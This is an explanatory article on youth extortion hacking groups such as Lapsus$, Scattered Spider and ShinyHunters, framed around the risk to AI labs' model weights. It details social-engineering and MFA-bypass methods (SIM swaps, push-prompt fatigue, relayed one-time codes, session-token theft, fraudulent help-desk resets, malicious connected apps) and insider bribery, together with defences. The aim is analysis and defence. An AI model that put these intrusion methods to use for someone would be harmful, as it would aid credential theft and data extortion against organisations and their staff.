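# What teenage extortion hacking groups reveal about threats to frontier model weights

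## Who are these groups, and what could they steal from an AI lab?

Lapsus$, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters are loose groups of mostly young hackers, some of them teenagers. Since about 2020, they have broken into large organisations, copied their data and demanded money to keep it private. They mostly tricked employees, bribed them or bought stolen passwords, and rarely needed a new technical discovery, yet they got into companies with very large security budgets, including Microsoft. The firms that build the most capable AI systems also have employees, contractors and help desks. A thief who copied the weights of their models would have the models themselves.

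### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a modest amount of program code and a very large table of these numbers, which training adjusts gradually over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Much of the expense of making a frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability of its time) goes into producing the weights. They are stored as files, and a trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive. Anyone who copies the files can run the model if they have enough hardware, which for a large model means a server full of expensive AI chips.

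Ordinary users never have access to the weights. They send requests to the company's servers, where the company can record the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. This limits the harm from a stolen password, because the company can reset it. The company can also cut off an outsider who gains access to a model restricted to staff or selected customers, once somebody notices. But someone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without logs or filters, retrain it to stop refusing requests and pass it on, and the company cannot shut down or recover the copy.

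A "breach" at an AI company might mean any of several levels of access. An intruder who talks a help desk into issuing a new password may get inside the network but see only email and chat. With an engineer's login, an intruder may be able to query an unreleased model but not read the files that contain its weights.

Source code is probably the closest thing to model weights that these groups regularly steal. In March 2022, Lapsus$ announced that it was releasing code from Microsoft. Krebs on Security (2022) reported Microsoft's response that it does not rely on the secrecy of its code for security, and that outsiders reading the code adds no risk. Other companies may be more concerned about leaks, but this position is at least coherent for source code. A lab that keeps its weights closed cannot take the same position, because its protection depends on the weights staying secret.

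Data extortion means stealing data and demanding money not to publish or sell it. In classic ransomware attacks, criminals instead encrypt the victim's files and sell the key, so good backups help a great deal. Some groups now steal data without encrypting any files, and backups don't protect victims from the threat of disclosure. The FBI describes one of these groups, Silent Ransom Group, as seeking rapid access, immediate exfiltration (moving the stolen data out of the victim's systems) and then payment under threat of disclosure.

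A victim who pays an extortion group gets only a promise that the stolen data won't be published. When hackers took 780 GB of source code from the game maker Electronic Arts in 2021, they asked for money in exchange for not publishing it, but a company that pays cannot check whether the hackers kept a copy. It may not know what they have, because extortionists also exaggerate their access, as the FBI noted in *ShinyHunters* (2026), a public warning. A lab that paid over stolen weights would be worse off than a retailer that paid over customer records, because a thief who kept a copy would still have a working model.

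These groups usually get in through social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or information. In its description of Lapsus$, Krebs on Security also uses the term for bribing people at the target company and at partners such as call centres. Much of the groups' effort goes into defeating multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code or a physical key.

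### The Com and the groups that came out of it

Many of the hackers come from the Com, short for the Community, which the FBI (2025) describes as a primarily English-speaking, international set of interconnected online networks. The FBI puts its current and recent membership in the thousands and says many members are minors. Besides company break-ins, the offences the FBI lists include sextortion of minors, child sexual abuse material, violent crime and "swatting", a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home. The FBI calls the subset that does intrusions Hacker Com and says its members join forces around a shared goal, add others and splinter when that suits them. A "group" here is therefore more like a crew that works together for a series of jobs than a gang with fixed membership.

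Lapsus$ is the best documented of these crews, thanks to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with LAPSUS$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a panel of government officials and private security experts, placed the group mainly in the United Kingdom and Brazil and counted 8 to 10 known members as of April 2022. By some accounts Lapsus$ grew out of two earlier groups, including the Recursion Team, which specialised in swatting and in SIM swaps, which move a victim's phone number to the attacker's SIM card so that the attacker receives the victim's calls and login codes. Researchers began to track Lapsus$ as a named group between September and December 2021. The Board received no evidence that the group worked for a state.

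Lapsus$ was also unusually public. By March 2022 it had more than 45,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, where it announced attacks, advertised for insiders and polled subscribers on its next target. Microsoft was able to interrupt the download of its source code because Lapsus$ boasted of its access before the download finished. The Board knew of no messages on the public channel after 30 March 2022, but the wider run of attacks it studied continued until late that year.

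Scattered Spider is another offshoot of the Com that focuses on ransomware and data extortion, according to CyberScoop. It was active during some of the same period as Lapsus$. Krebs on Security reported that Tyler Buchanan, a senior member of Scattered Spider, has admitted his part in a series of text-message phishing attacks in the summer of 2022.

ShinyHunters is older than either. The security firm Cyble dates its activity from 2020, according to ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026). The group specialises in bulk theft, and the FBI describes it taking millions of customer records at once. Between October 2025 and mid-October 2026 its leak site, where extortionists list victims and publish what they took, carried 161 entries, and 114 of the 157 named victims were in the United States. Brett Leatherman, an FBI official quoted in Lynch's *Dutch National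 Police arrest member of group that claimed to have hacked* (2026), alleged that one suspect and his associates had hit more than 140 organisations since 2025 and received at least $70 million in payments. That victim count is of the same order as the number on the group's own leak site.

In 2025 hackers began using a combined name, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. Krebs on Security's *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* (2025) describes this as a presumed merger of all three groups, whose members use many of the same chat channels on the Com.

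Their main victims, by date:

- **2021:** Hackers tried to extort Electronic Arts; at least one of them appears to have joined Lapsus$ later.
- **December 2021:** Lapsus$ sent an extortion demand to Brazil's Ministry of Health.
- **By March 2022:** Lapsus$ had posted screenshots of internal tools tied to Nvidia, Samsung and Vodafone.
- **March 2022:** Microsoft and Okta, a firm that manages logins for other companies, disclosed breaches by Lapsus$.
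- **September 2023:** The casino operators MGM Resorts and Caesars disclosed attacks that researchers attribute to Scattered Spider.
- **2024:** ShinyHunters took data from customers of the cloud firm Snowflake, Ticketmaster and AT&T among them.
- **August 2024:** Scattered Spider crippled Transport for London, which runs the capital's public transport.
- **April 2025:** Investigators linked Scattered Spider to an attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer.
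- **From May 2025:** Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters took customer data that companies kept with Salesforce, and later threatened some three dozen firms, including Toyota, FedEx and UPS.
- **May 2026:** ShinyHunters disrupted Canvas, a teaching platform that schools and universities across the United States use.
- **September 2026:** ShinyHunters stole personal data on thousands of FBI agents.
- **September 2026:** ShinyHunters was extorting a former Boeing business unit when police in Jordan detained a suspected leader.

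Figures for the size of these thefts often come from the thieves. In the Canvas case, Krebs on Security reported a threat to leak data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 institutions. Cal OES's *ShinyHunters Compromise of Canvas LMS* (2026), a California government bulletin, recorded a claim of 3.65 terabytes from more than 9,000 institutions. If that claim is even roughly right, the group has already moved more data than a trillion-weight model would take up, and size alone would do little to protect a model's weights from theft.

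### How teenage, and how much the names mean

Some of the people linked to these groups were teenagers. The apparent leader of Lapsus$ was 17 in March 2022, when British police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in connection with a hacking group. The hacker known as Rey, one of three administrators of the Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters channel, was 16 when a journalist identified him in November 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement*). No court has convicted him.

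Others are clearly adults. Buchanan was 24 when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. In September 2026, Dutch police arrested a suspected member of ShinyHunters. Police gave his age as 24, according to ABC News' *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (2026), while Krebs on Security reported that he was 23. Australian police arrested two suspects, aged 21 and 23, in August 2026 in connection with a separate extortion group called TeamPCP (Krebs on Security, 2026). ShinyHunters may also have had help from people with established careers. Sources close to the US investigation told Krebs on Security that an executive at a ransom-negotiation firm, which bargains with extortionists on behalf of victims, helped run the site that pressed victims to pay.

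These ages come mostly from arrests and court cases, which can take years, so a defendant's age at the plea overstates his age when he was hacking. Buchanan, for example, was 20 or 21 in the summer of 2022. Government Technology says members of the Com as a whole are typically 11 to 25, which is a better description than "teenage" because it includes people who started young and continued into their twenties.

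The groups' names need to be treated with more caution than their members' ages. Anyone can open a Telegram channel called ShinyHunters, and a famous name helps to frighten victims into paying. The security firm Sekoia notes in *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters* that the name has outlasted its founders' convictions. By autumn 2026, several parties were claiming it at once. Krebs on Security treats Rey as a suspected leader of ShinyHunters, whereas Marchive (2026), in *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters*, describes him as leading a separate group that was trying to take over the name.

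When a new leak site appeared under the name that November, *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site* (Ofonagoro, 2026) called the return unverified. A week later, Cyble judged the site genuine and dismissed two rival claimants as imposters, one of whom had been running a "Scattered Lapsus Hunters" channel. Cyble relied on cryptographic signing keys and a forum account that both date from 2020. This is decent evidence that somebody still controls the old keys, but keys can be passed on and don't identify who holds them. The "Lapsus$" in the combined name is even weaker evidence of a link to the past, because a group could use it without involving any member from 2022. In 2023, the Review Board could not tell whether the original members had gone quiet, joined other groups or rebranded.

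### The Review Board's inquiry

The Board's review is the main official source on how these groups work. Its investigators interviewed or sent written questions to nearly 40 organisations and individuals, including victims, police forces, incident responders and firms that track criminals. They also reviewed about 130 public sources. Where they could, they preferred first-hand witnesses.

The Board could not compel evidence, and its chair and deputy chair, Robert Silvers and Heather Adkins, wrote that some known victims of Lapsus$ declined to take part. They wanted Congress to grant a limited subpoena power. The Board also chose which victims to approach based on what those victims had already disclosed, so a company that paid and told no one was unlikely to appear in its report. Many of the footnotes cite only an unnamed "Cybersecurity Company", which outsiders cannot check. The Board also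 drew on press coverage, including Krebs on Security, so agreement between the report and the press is not always independent confirmation.

Experts disagreed about which group had done what, and the Board did not try to settle it. It studied Lapsus$ together with several related groups, such as Yanluowang, Karakurt and 0ktapus (a label that researchers now generally connect with Scattered Spider), and mostly referred to "threat actors" without distinguishing among them. Its catalogue of techniques therefore covers what these groups together could do between 2021 and early 2023, and should not all be credited to eight or ten people in Britain and Brazil. For an AI lab, this combined record is arguably more useful than one for a single group, because members move between groups and take their methods with them.

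## How did they get past passwords and multi-factor authentication?

Most of these intrusions began with a real employee's password. Getting past the second login check was harder, but the hackers had at least six ways to do it. These methods worked because the logins' designers had relied on assumptions about how people or phone companies behave. None required breaking cryptography, and researchers saw no use of previously unknown software flaws in the attacks that the Cyber Safety Review Board studied.

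### The usual course of an intrusion

The hackers started by reading about the company. Job titles, profile pictures and department structures are easy to find online, and they show whom to call and whom to impersonate. Some callers deceived staff only to learn how the business worked and what it would do in a crisis. Members of Lapsus$ also posed as police and sent technology companies fake emergency requests for customer data, because US law lets a provider release this data immediately when someone's life is in danger. A researcher told the Board that criminals had sent such requests from at least 112 internet domains, some of which belonged to police forces.

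Next they needed a password, which they got by phishing or by buying data from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and other login data from an infected computer. Brokers sell this data, so attackers don't have to infect anyone themselves. The Board put the cost of starting such an attack at a few thousand dollars. It also found that expensive security software on company computers did not protect staff identities against social engineering. Such software also can't protect a work password that an employee saved on a home computer the company doesn't manage.

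An intruder with a password and a way past the second factor had roughly the access of one employee, which is often not much. To get more, the hackers searched the company's chat and documents for further credentials. They found administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet, keys to cloud accounts in Slack messages, and internal pages explaining how to reach the source code. A login with a real administrator's password is hard to spot because it looks like ordinary work in the company's records. This stage could take technical skill as well as deception. One security company estimated that 40 to 60% of Lapsus$ break-ins involved attacks on Active Directory, the Microsoft system many companies use to manage staff accounts and permissions.

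Some intruders then created new accounts, or registered their own devices as the second factor, so they could return. Theft tended to follow quickly and with little planning, in what the Board describes as a "smash-and-grab" approach that sometimes missed the more valuable data. Lapsus$ also sometimes joined the channels where victims were discussing their response, and in one case it took over a shared screen and deleted resources while the victim watched.

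According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker who broke into the company in September 2022 probably bought a contractor's password after malware had infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a request for approval, and eventually the contractor accepted one. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and used them to gain higher permissions in Slack and Google's office software. The attacker downloaded some Slack messages and information from a tool the finance team used for invoices, then announced the intrusion to the whole company on Slack.

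Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps or the databases that hold sensitive customer data. It published this four days after its first announcement, while the investigation was still open, so the finding is provisional. Still, it is plausible that an attacker with enough access to embarrass Uber in front of its whole staff did not reach what the company most needed to protect.

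### Six ways round the second factor

A second factor should show that whoever typed the password also has something that belongs to the employee. Some types do this much more reliably than others.

A company that sends login codes by text message or voice call relies on the mobile operator to keep each employee's number assigned to the right phone. In a SIM swap, the attacker uses the operator's own systems to move the number to another phone, which then receives the codes. Lapsus$ did this by taking over accounts of operators' employees and contractors and making the change in the operators' customer-management tools. Other attackers used devices stolen from phone shops. Lapsus$ also tried to take over the mobile accounts of FBI and Defense Department personnel but failed because those accounts had extra protection, so operators can evidently make swaps much harder, at least for some customers.

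Many companies send a prompt to an app instead, and the employee taps to approve the login. The prompt appears whenever anybody enters the right password, so an intruder who has the password can trigger one after another, sometimes late at night, until the employee gives in. The scheme works only if employees approve only their own logins. At Uber, a contractor approved an intruder's login, perhaps only to stop the phone buzzing. A paid insider can also approve a prompt on purpose. Number matching makes an accidental approval much less likely, because the employee has to type a number from the login screen into the app and cannot see the intruder's screen. The Board called it an improvement for some organisations, but an intruder can call the employee, claim to be from IT and read the number out.

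Apps that generate one-time codes don't rely on the mobile operator, but the codes aren't tied to the real login page, so an employee can be tricked into typing one into a fake page. Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, analyzed a fake login page that exploited this. The page asked for a username and password and immediately sent them to the attacker over Telegram. The attacker could then enter them on the real page, which at many companies would ask for a code. The fake page asked the employee for that code too, and the attacker could use it before it expired. Codes expire quickly to limit the use of stolen ones, but this doesn't help when the attacker is logging in at the same time as the victim.

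Attackers can also skip the login by stealing a session token, a string of characters that a website gives the browser after a successful login. The browser presents the token with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The site treats anyone who presents a valid copy as the user, on the assumption that the token never leaves the browser that received it. Infostealers copy these tokens, and some fake login sites capture them as they pass through. The real site issues the token after checking the second factor, so an attacker who steals it doesn't have to pass that check, however strong the factor is. The Board suggested that online services reissue the tokens automatically, possibly every hour, and pointed to proposals that would tie each token to one device.

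The fifth way in was through help desks, which restore access for employees who forget passwords or lose phones. Attackers researched an employee, including the answers to their security questions, then called the help desk and persuaded staff to reset that employee's credentials. This worked because staff accepted knowledge of personal facts as proof of identity, and much of that information is now public or for sale.

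The sixth way is to get an employee to approve a malicious connected app. A connected app is an outside program that a user authorises to read data from an online service. The employee logs in to the real site with their real second factor, then authorises a program that belongs to the caller. The approval page helps only if the employee knows whose program it is. MFA does not prevent this mistake, because it checks who is logging in and not what they approve afterwards.

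### Marks & Spencer and the Salesforce calls

The attack on Marks & Spencer shows how much damage one act of impersonation can lead to. Its chairman, Archie Norman, described the attack to MPs in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers got in on 17 April 2025 through what he called "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a particular person and had that person's details. "They didn't just rock up and say 'Would you change my password?'", Norman told the committee. A third party was also part of the entry.

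This is consistent with a fraudulent reset, but it doesn't show who deceived whom. Norman had reason to be vague because the police investigation was still under way. He did say that the company had two-factor authentication and password controls, and that about 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on its systems. In his view, such a company has to assume that somebody will get in.

Marks & Spencer noticed the intruders on the afternoon of 19 April, two days after they entered, and first heard from them directly about a week after the entry. It shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack, and the long closure of its online shop caused much of the financial damage. The company estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other savings. Its old systems made the damage worse because, according to Norman, they were hard to divide into separate compartments.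 The first deception alone doesn't explain a loss on that scale, because an intruder who takes over one account in a well-divided network can reach much less of it.

In the Salesforce thefts of 2025, attackers took companies' customer records without exploiting any flaw in Salesforce's software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes callers who posed as IT support and talked employees through approving a connected app. The app was often an altered version of Salesforce's tool for moving large amounts of data. Sometimes its name resembled that of a support-ticket system, to match the caller's story. Once the employee approved it, the attackers could search the company's records and copy them in bulk. They sometimes also asked for passwords and MFA codes during the call, and went on to take data from other services such as Microsoft 365.

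Google counted at least 20 victims in the US and Europe by early June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. That same month, intruders took business names and contact details from one of Google's own Salesforce accounts. The data was mostly public, but the breach shows that even a technically strong company can still be vulnerable to a phone call.

In one theft, the victim detected the copying and revoked the app's access after the attackers had taken about 10% of the data. In another, the attackers tested with small requests and then quickly extracted entire tables. Restricting which employees can approve new apps would have stopped many of these calls from succeeding. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends this restriction, along with alerts on large downloads. Both measures limit what an employee can give away by mistake, so they work even when the caller is convincing.

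### Twilio and Cloudflare

In July 2022, attackers texted employees of two technology companies, Cloudflare and Twilio, with links to fake copies of each company's Okta login page. Twilio provides messaging services to other businesses. Cloudflare found evidence from the attackers' server that they were also targeting Twilio, so this was very probably one campaign. The attacks became public in August.

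Some Twilio employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to reach internal administrative tools. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) found that the breach affected 209 of its more than 270,000 customers, and that the attackers registered additional devices on the accounts of 93 users of Authy, a Twilio app that generates login codes. Those 93 people may never have received a phishing message, but the break-in at Twilio was enough to put their second factor at risk.

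At Cloudflare, at least 76 employees received the texts in less than a minute, and three typed in their passwords. The attackers tried those passwords on the real login page but could not get in because Cloudflare required a physical security key for every application.

A security key defeats this kind of fake page because the employee never handles a secret that could be passed on. When the employee registers the key with a website, the key creates a pair of linked numbers, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge, the key signs it with the private number, and the site checks the signature with the public number. The browser also includes in the response the address of the site it is actually connected to. On a fake page that address is wrong, so the real site rejects the login. An employee who is fooled by the page can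 still give away their password, but nothing else useful to the attacker.

The keys probably explain nearly all of the difference between the two companies at the first step. Some of Cloudflare's staff fell for the message, and the login records show attempts with correct passwords that failed at the key. Quick reporting alone would hardly have been enough. Employees began to report the texts at 22:50, and the security team had blocked the fake site on company devices by 22:52, but it did not finish resetting the stolen passwords until 23:37. The 47 minutes between the first reports and the last reset would have been ample time for the attackers to use a one-time code.

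However, the companies also differed in other ways. Twilio became aware of the intrusion on 4 August, some weeks after the first texts, and last observed unauthorised activity on 9 August. Cloudflare had a security team on duty around the clock, encouraged staff to report anything odd, and did not reprimand the three employees who fell for the message. Those habits would have limited the damage even if somebody had got in. The fake page also went on to offer a program to control the victim's computer remotely. None of the three got that far, and a key does not stop an employee from installing software. Cloudflare, which sells security products, says that its other protections would have blocked the program, but the attack didn't test this.

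Twilio's second factor at the time is also unclear. Twilio reported only that it adopted stronger measures afterwards and gave all employees FIDO2 keys. FIDO2 is the standard behind these keys and behind passkeys, which do the same job on a phone or laptop. The comparison is therefore good evidence that keys protect against fake login pages, since the mechanism is clear and Cloudflare saw it work, but weaker evidence that a company with keys will have fewer breaches overall.

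### Logins that no employee makes

A later attack on Cloudflare supports this. On 18 October 2023, the company discovered that intruders had entered its Okta system with an authentication token stolen at Okta, so they didn't have to fool a Cloudflare employee or get past a security key. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the security team contained the attack before it affected customers.

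The Okta breach had also exposed other credentials. Cloudflare replaced thousands of them but missed four, an access token and three service accounts, because staff believed they were unused. A service account is a login for a program. Since a program cannot touch a security key, it usually logs in with a stored secret, which works for anyone who obtains it. In November 2023 an intruder used the missed credentials to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki, its bug database and later its source-code system.

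Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the intruder searched Cloudflare's wiki for words such as "secret" and "token". The intruder opened only 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of more than two million tickets, including tickets about ways to bypass MFA and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. These choices suggest that the intruder wanted deeper access and had little interest in customer data. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the intruder had taken 76 collections of source code out of its systems, so it decided to treat them as stolen.

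Cloudflare believes that a state was behind this attack, so it does not belong in the record of the teenage groups. The method is still relevant because Lapsus$ also searched companies' internal documents for credentials. Cloudflare's keys and access rules helped keep the intruder out of other systems. An automatic alert exposed the intrusion on 23 November, eight days after the intruder first entered the wiki, and Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials.

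In August 2025 Cloudflare lost data again, this time through a supplier. Cloudflare used Drift, a chatbot from Salesloft that had a standing connection to Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Intruders broke into Salesloft and stole the credentials for such connections. The attack affected more than 700 organisations between 8 and 18 August, according to SC Media. Neither Google nor Cloudflare tracks these intruders under the label Google uses for the Salesforce callers, so they may well be a separate group.

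Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the theft from its logs. The intruder first logged in on 12 August and spent several days learning how the data was organised and how many requests the system would allow. On 17 August a single automated job copied the text of customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the problem from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August. It found 104 access tokens for its own services in the stolen text, which customers may have pasted into support messages. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

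A company can therefore do what the Board recommends for its staff and still be open to attack in other ways. Ways to protect stored secrets include keeping a complete list of them, replacing them often and giving each program only the access it needs. Cloudflare's mistake in 2023 was essentially that it failed to keep accurate track of its secrets.

### What the larger studies measured

Case histories come from companies with an incident to report, so they are weak evidence of how often a defence works. Google had better data because it could watch attacks on its own users. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for further proof of identity, and the researchers measured how often each type of proof kept the hijacker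 out.

Codes sent by text message stopped all automated attempts, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 100%, 99% and 90% respectively. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. The figures for targeted attacks are the relevant ones here because these groups choose their victims and keep trying. Even those figures may overstate the protection phone prompts offer, since the study predates the attacks in which Lapsus$ and others wore people down with repeated prompts.

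A Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., 2023), estimated that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. The study examined business accounts on Microsoft's login service that had shown suspicious activity, and reviewers checked by hand which ones an attacker had taken over. Dedicated MFA apps protected accounts better than text messages.

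The Board cites this paper in the passage where it finds that common forms of MFA are not sufficient against attackers like Lapsus$. The two findings are compatible because Microsoft measured the average risk to an account, and most attacks on an average account are automated attempts that stop at the first obstacle. A group targeting one company can try hundreds of employees and needs only one to make a mistake.

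In the Cloudflare case, three of about 76 recipients, or roughly 4%, gave up their passwords. If training had halved that rate to 2%, and each employee had decided independently, the chance that all 76 would resist would have been 0.98^76, or about 22%. The attackers would still have had about a 78% chance of getting at least one password. The real figure would vary with the message and the staff, but halving the error rate would reduce the company's risk by less than half.

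Training may not come close to halving the rate at which employees fall for phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California San Diego's health system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Employees who clicked received different kinds of training or, in the control group, none. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The researchers also found no significant link between how recently employees had completed the annual security course and how likely they were to fail.

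The content of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an email password, while about 30% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Most people spent very little time on the training page. Employees who completed an interactive version did better afterwards, but that may be because they were more careful to begin with.

The Board was more hopeful about training. It recommended frequent sessions, possibly monthly, and cited a company whose own case study reported a dramatic improvement in spotting simulated phishing after it trained almost 100,000 employees and contractors. The case study had no comparison group, and the San Diego trial is much stronger evidence. But the trial tested whether people click, and the Board's example also included an increase in reporting. Cloudflare's first reports came within about a minute of the texts.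 It may be worth paying to train staff to report odd messages quickly, even if it isn't worth paying to train them never to be fooled.

The Board found that organisations with several mature layers of defence resisted best, particularly those that used MFA based on apps or physical tokens or could detect suspicious account activity quickly. Organisations that had a response plan and followed it suffered less. FIDO2 keys and similar hardware were the most resilient type of MFA, which agrees with Google's figures and the Cloudflare case. However, the Board did not publish how many organisations with each defence resisted attack. Its ranking of MFA types is better supported than its broader advice because there is a clear technical reason for the ranking.

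### The weak point moves to account recovery

A login is only as secure as the easiest way to replace its credentials. If a company gives every employee a security key, someone will eventually lose one, and the company will have to accept some other proof of identity. An attacker who can supply that proof does not need the key. After a fraudulent reset, the attacker may even register a new key and use it to log in from then on.

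Better logins also make help desks more attractive to attackers. In 2022, a fake login page that relayed codes was enough to get into many companies. If security keys block that method, persuading support staff over the phone becomes relatively more useful. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers increasingly target IT support staff in 2025, although that could have other causes too, such as the success of earlier calls.

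Identity checks at the help desk offer some protection against impostors, but they vary a lot in quality. Asking for a date of birth or a manager's name is almost useless against someone who has researched the employee. Calling the employee back on the number in the company's records is better, because the impostor then also needs control of that number, though a SIM swap provides it. At least one organisation that the Board consulted introduced video checks for MFA resets, so that a support worker can compare the caller's face with a photograph on file. These checks are much harder to pass than a voice call, unless the impostor can fake the video.

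A company could also delay resets and notify the employee's other devices and a manager, so that an employee who did not ask for a reset has a chance to stop it. For SIM swaps, the Board similarly recommended that operators consider waiting up to 24 hours when a customer cannot produce good credentials, and warn the account holder in the meantime. Giving each employee a spare key in advance is simpler, since it reduces the number of genuine emergencies and lets the help desk treat the remaining requests with more suspicion.

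A busy support worker who wants to help is a poor last check, particularly when the caller seems to be a senior colleague locked out before a meeting. If the software requires a second person to approve each new credential, the caller has to deceive two people. The Board also recommends that staff pass a phishing-resistant check of their own before each sensitive action. That would stop an intruder who had only stolen a support worker's session, but it would not help if the support worker believed the caller.

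Employees also need a way to check calls from the help desk. The Salesforce callers pretended to be the help desk and rang employees, so stricter questions for people who call the help desk would not have affected them. A rule that staff hang up and call back on an internal number would have, if people had followed it.

These checks can also block or delay legitimate users, so companies will be tempted to relax them. In the Google study, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for it. The phone industry told the Board that customers who have lost their identity documents, are travelling abroad or are escaping domestic abuse need a quick way to recover a number. There is also little evidence on how well each check works against a determined caller, because the Board records which measures companies adopted but not how many impostors those measures stopped.

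A company can ask employees whose accounts can change other people's access to appear in person whenever they lose a phone. These are the accounts that an intruder most wants to reset. Far fewer people hold them than the 50,000 at Marks & Spencer, which could hardly ask the same of everyone.

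## How do they buy help from insiders?

Making employees collect new security keys in person does not stop them from using those keys on a criminal's behalf. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. Extortion groups have advertised for insiders since at least 2021, and in a few cases there is good evidence that they found them.

### What an insider sells

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some recruits handed over their credentials. Others approved a login prompt that the hackers had triggered, or used their own access to do what the hackers asked. Microsoft, quoted by Krebs on Security, described another arrangement, in which the recruit installs a remote-control program on a work computer and lets the hackers take over.

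Some of these jobs are riskier for the recruit than others. Someone who gave away a password and approved a login prompt can later say that a fake page or a late-night prompt fooled them, and the login records will look much the same whether they were fooled or paid. A recruit who carries out a SIM swap or copies customer files usually leaves a record under their own name. But those jobs are the easiest for the hackers, because they don't have to enter the network at all.

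Security keys do little against a willing insider. A key confirms that its holder is present and connected to the real site, and a willing insider is both. If the insider has installed a remote-control program, the hackers work inside a session that the insider opened by logging in normally.

### What the hackers have offered

Lapsus$ made the best-known offer. In 2021 one of its core members posted messages on Reddit offering employees of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week for "inside jobs", which the Board describes as SIM swaps. The group later advertised on Telegram, often in both English and Portuguese, for insiders at phone companies, large software and gaming companies, hosting firms and call centres.

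In October 2020, an account that researcher Allison Nixon links to the same person offered $100,000 for previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The same sum would have paid one phone-company employee for five weeks at the highest advertised rate. Nixon told Krebs on Security that criminals had long used such methods against phone companies, and that Lapsus$ made it obvious how many other companies were easy targets.

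The $20,000 is an advertised maximum, and it isn't clear that anyone received it. Microsoft found that Lapsus$ sometimes got into companies by recruiting their employees, or employees of their suppliers and partners, but did not publish what the recruits were paid.

Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, described a more detailed offer in *'You'll never need to work again'* (2025). Someone using the name Syndicate messaged him on the app Signal and offered 15% of any ransom for access to his work computer. Syndicate then raised the offer to 25% and suggested a ransom of 1% of the BBC's total revenue, which would have made Tidy's share worth millions. Syndicate also promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000.

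Tidy told his editors and kept talking to the hackers. When he stalled, they flooded his phone with login prompts, the same trick that had worked on Uber's contractor. He approved none of them and called the BBC's security team, which cut off his access as a precaution. The hackers obtained nothing and did not pay him.

Syndicate claimed to belong to Medusa, a ransomware group that researchers generally place in Russia or an allied country, so the case is not evidence about the Com. The case is still useful because the target of the offer published its terms. Most of the money would have come only after a successful extortion, so the insider would have taken the risk first and then relied on anonymous criminals to pay. The deposit may have been meant to reassure the insider.

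### Coinbase's support agents

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, told investors and the public in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support staff outside the United States, who then copied customer records. The records included names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents, according to Claims Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). They gave no direct access to the cryptocurrency Coinbase held, but they helped criminals pose as Coinbase staff and talk customers into transferring their cryptocurrency.

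*Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) traced the theft to a service centre in Indore, India. TaskUs, a Texan outsourcer (an outside firm that runs support or other work for a company), employed the agents there. A source familiar with wages in the industry put their pay at $500 to $700 a month. The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated its costs at between $180 million and $400 million.

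A person who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that the Com carried out the theft. He said his team bribed the agents and collected the data, and other crews used it to deceive customers for a share of the proceeds. Two security researchers found him credible, and Coinbase did not dispute the screenshots he supplied. Nobody has proved who was behind the theft, but the division of labour fits the FBI's description of these groups.

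The most detailed account of the bribes comes from customers who are suing TaskUs. Weiss (2025) reported in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* that the plaintiffs allege the hackers paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. One agent allegedly took up to 200 photographs on some days and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. She and an accomplice allegedly recruited colleagues, including team leaders and managers.

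If that is right, an agent earned roughly a third of a month's wages for each photograph. The plaintiffs put the total paid at $500,000 or more, according to Digital Money Box's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K*. Their figures don't fit together well, because $500,000 would buy only 2,500 photographs at $200 each, far fewer than the number of customers on that one phone. Perhaps a photograph often showed several customers, the hackers did not pay for every photograph, or the true total was much higher.

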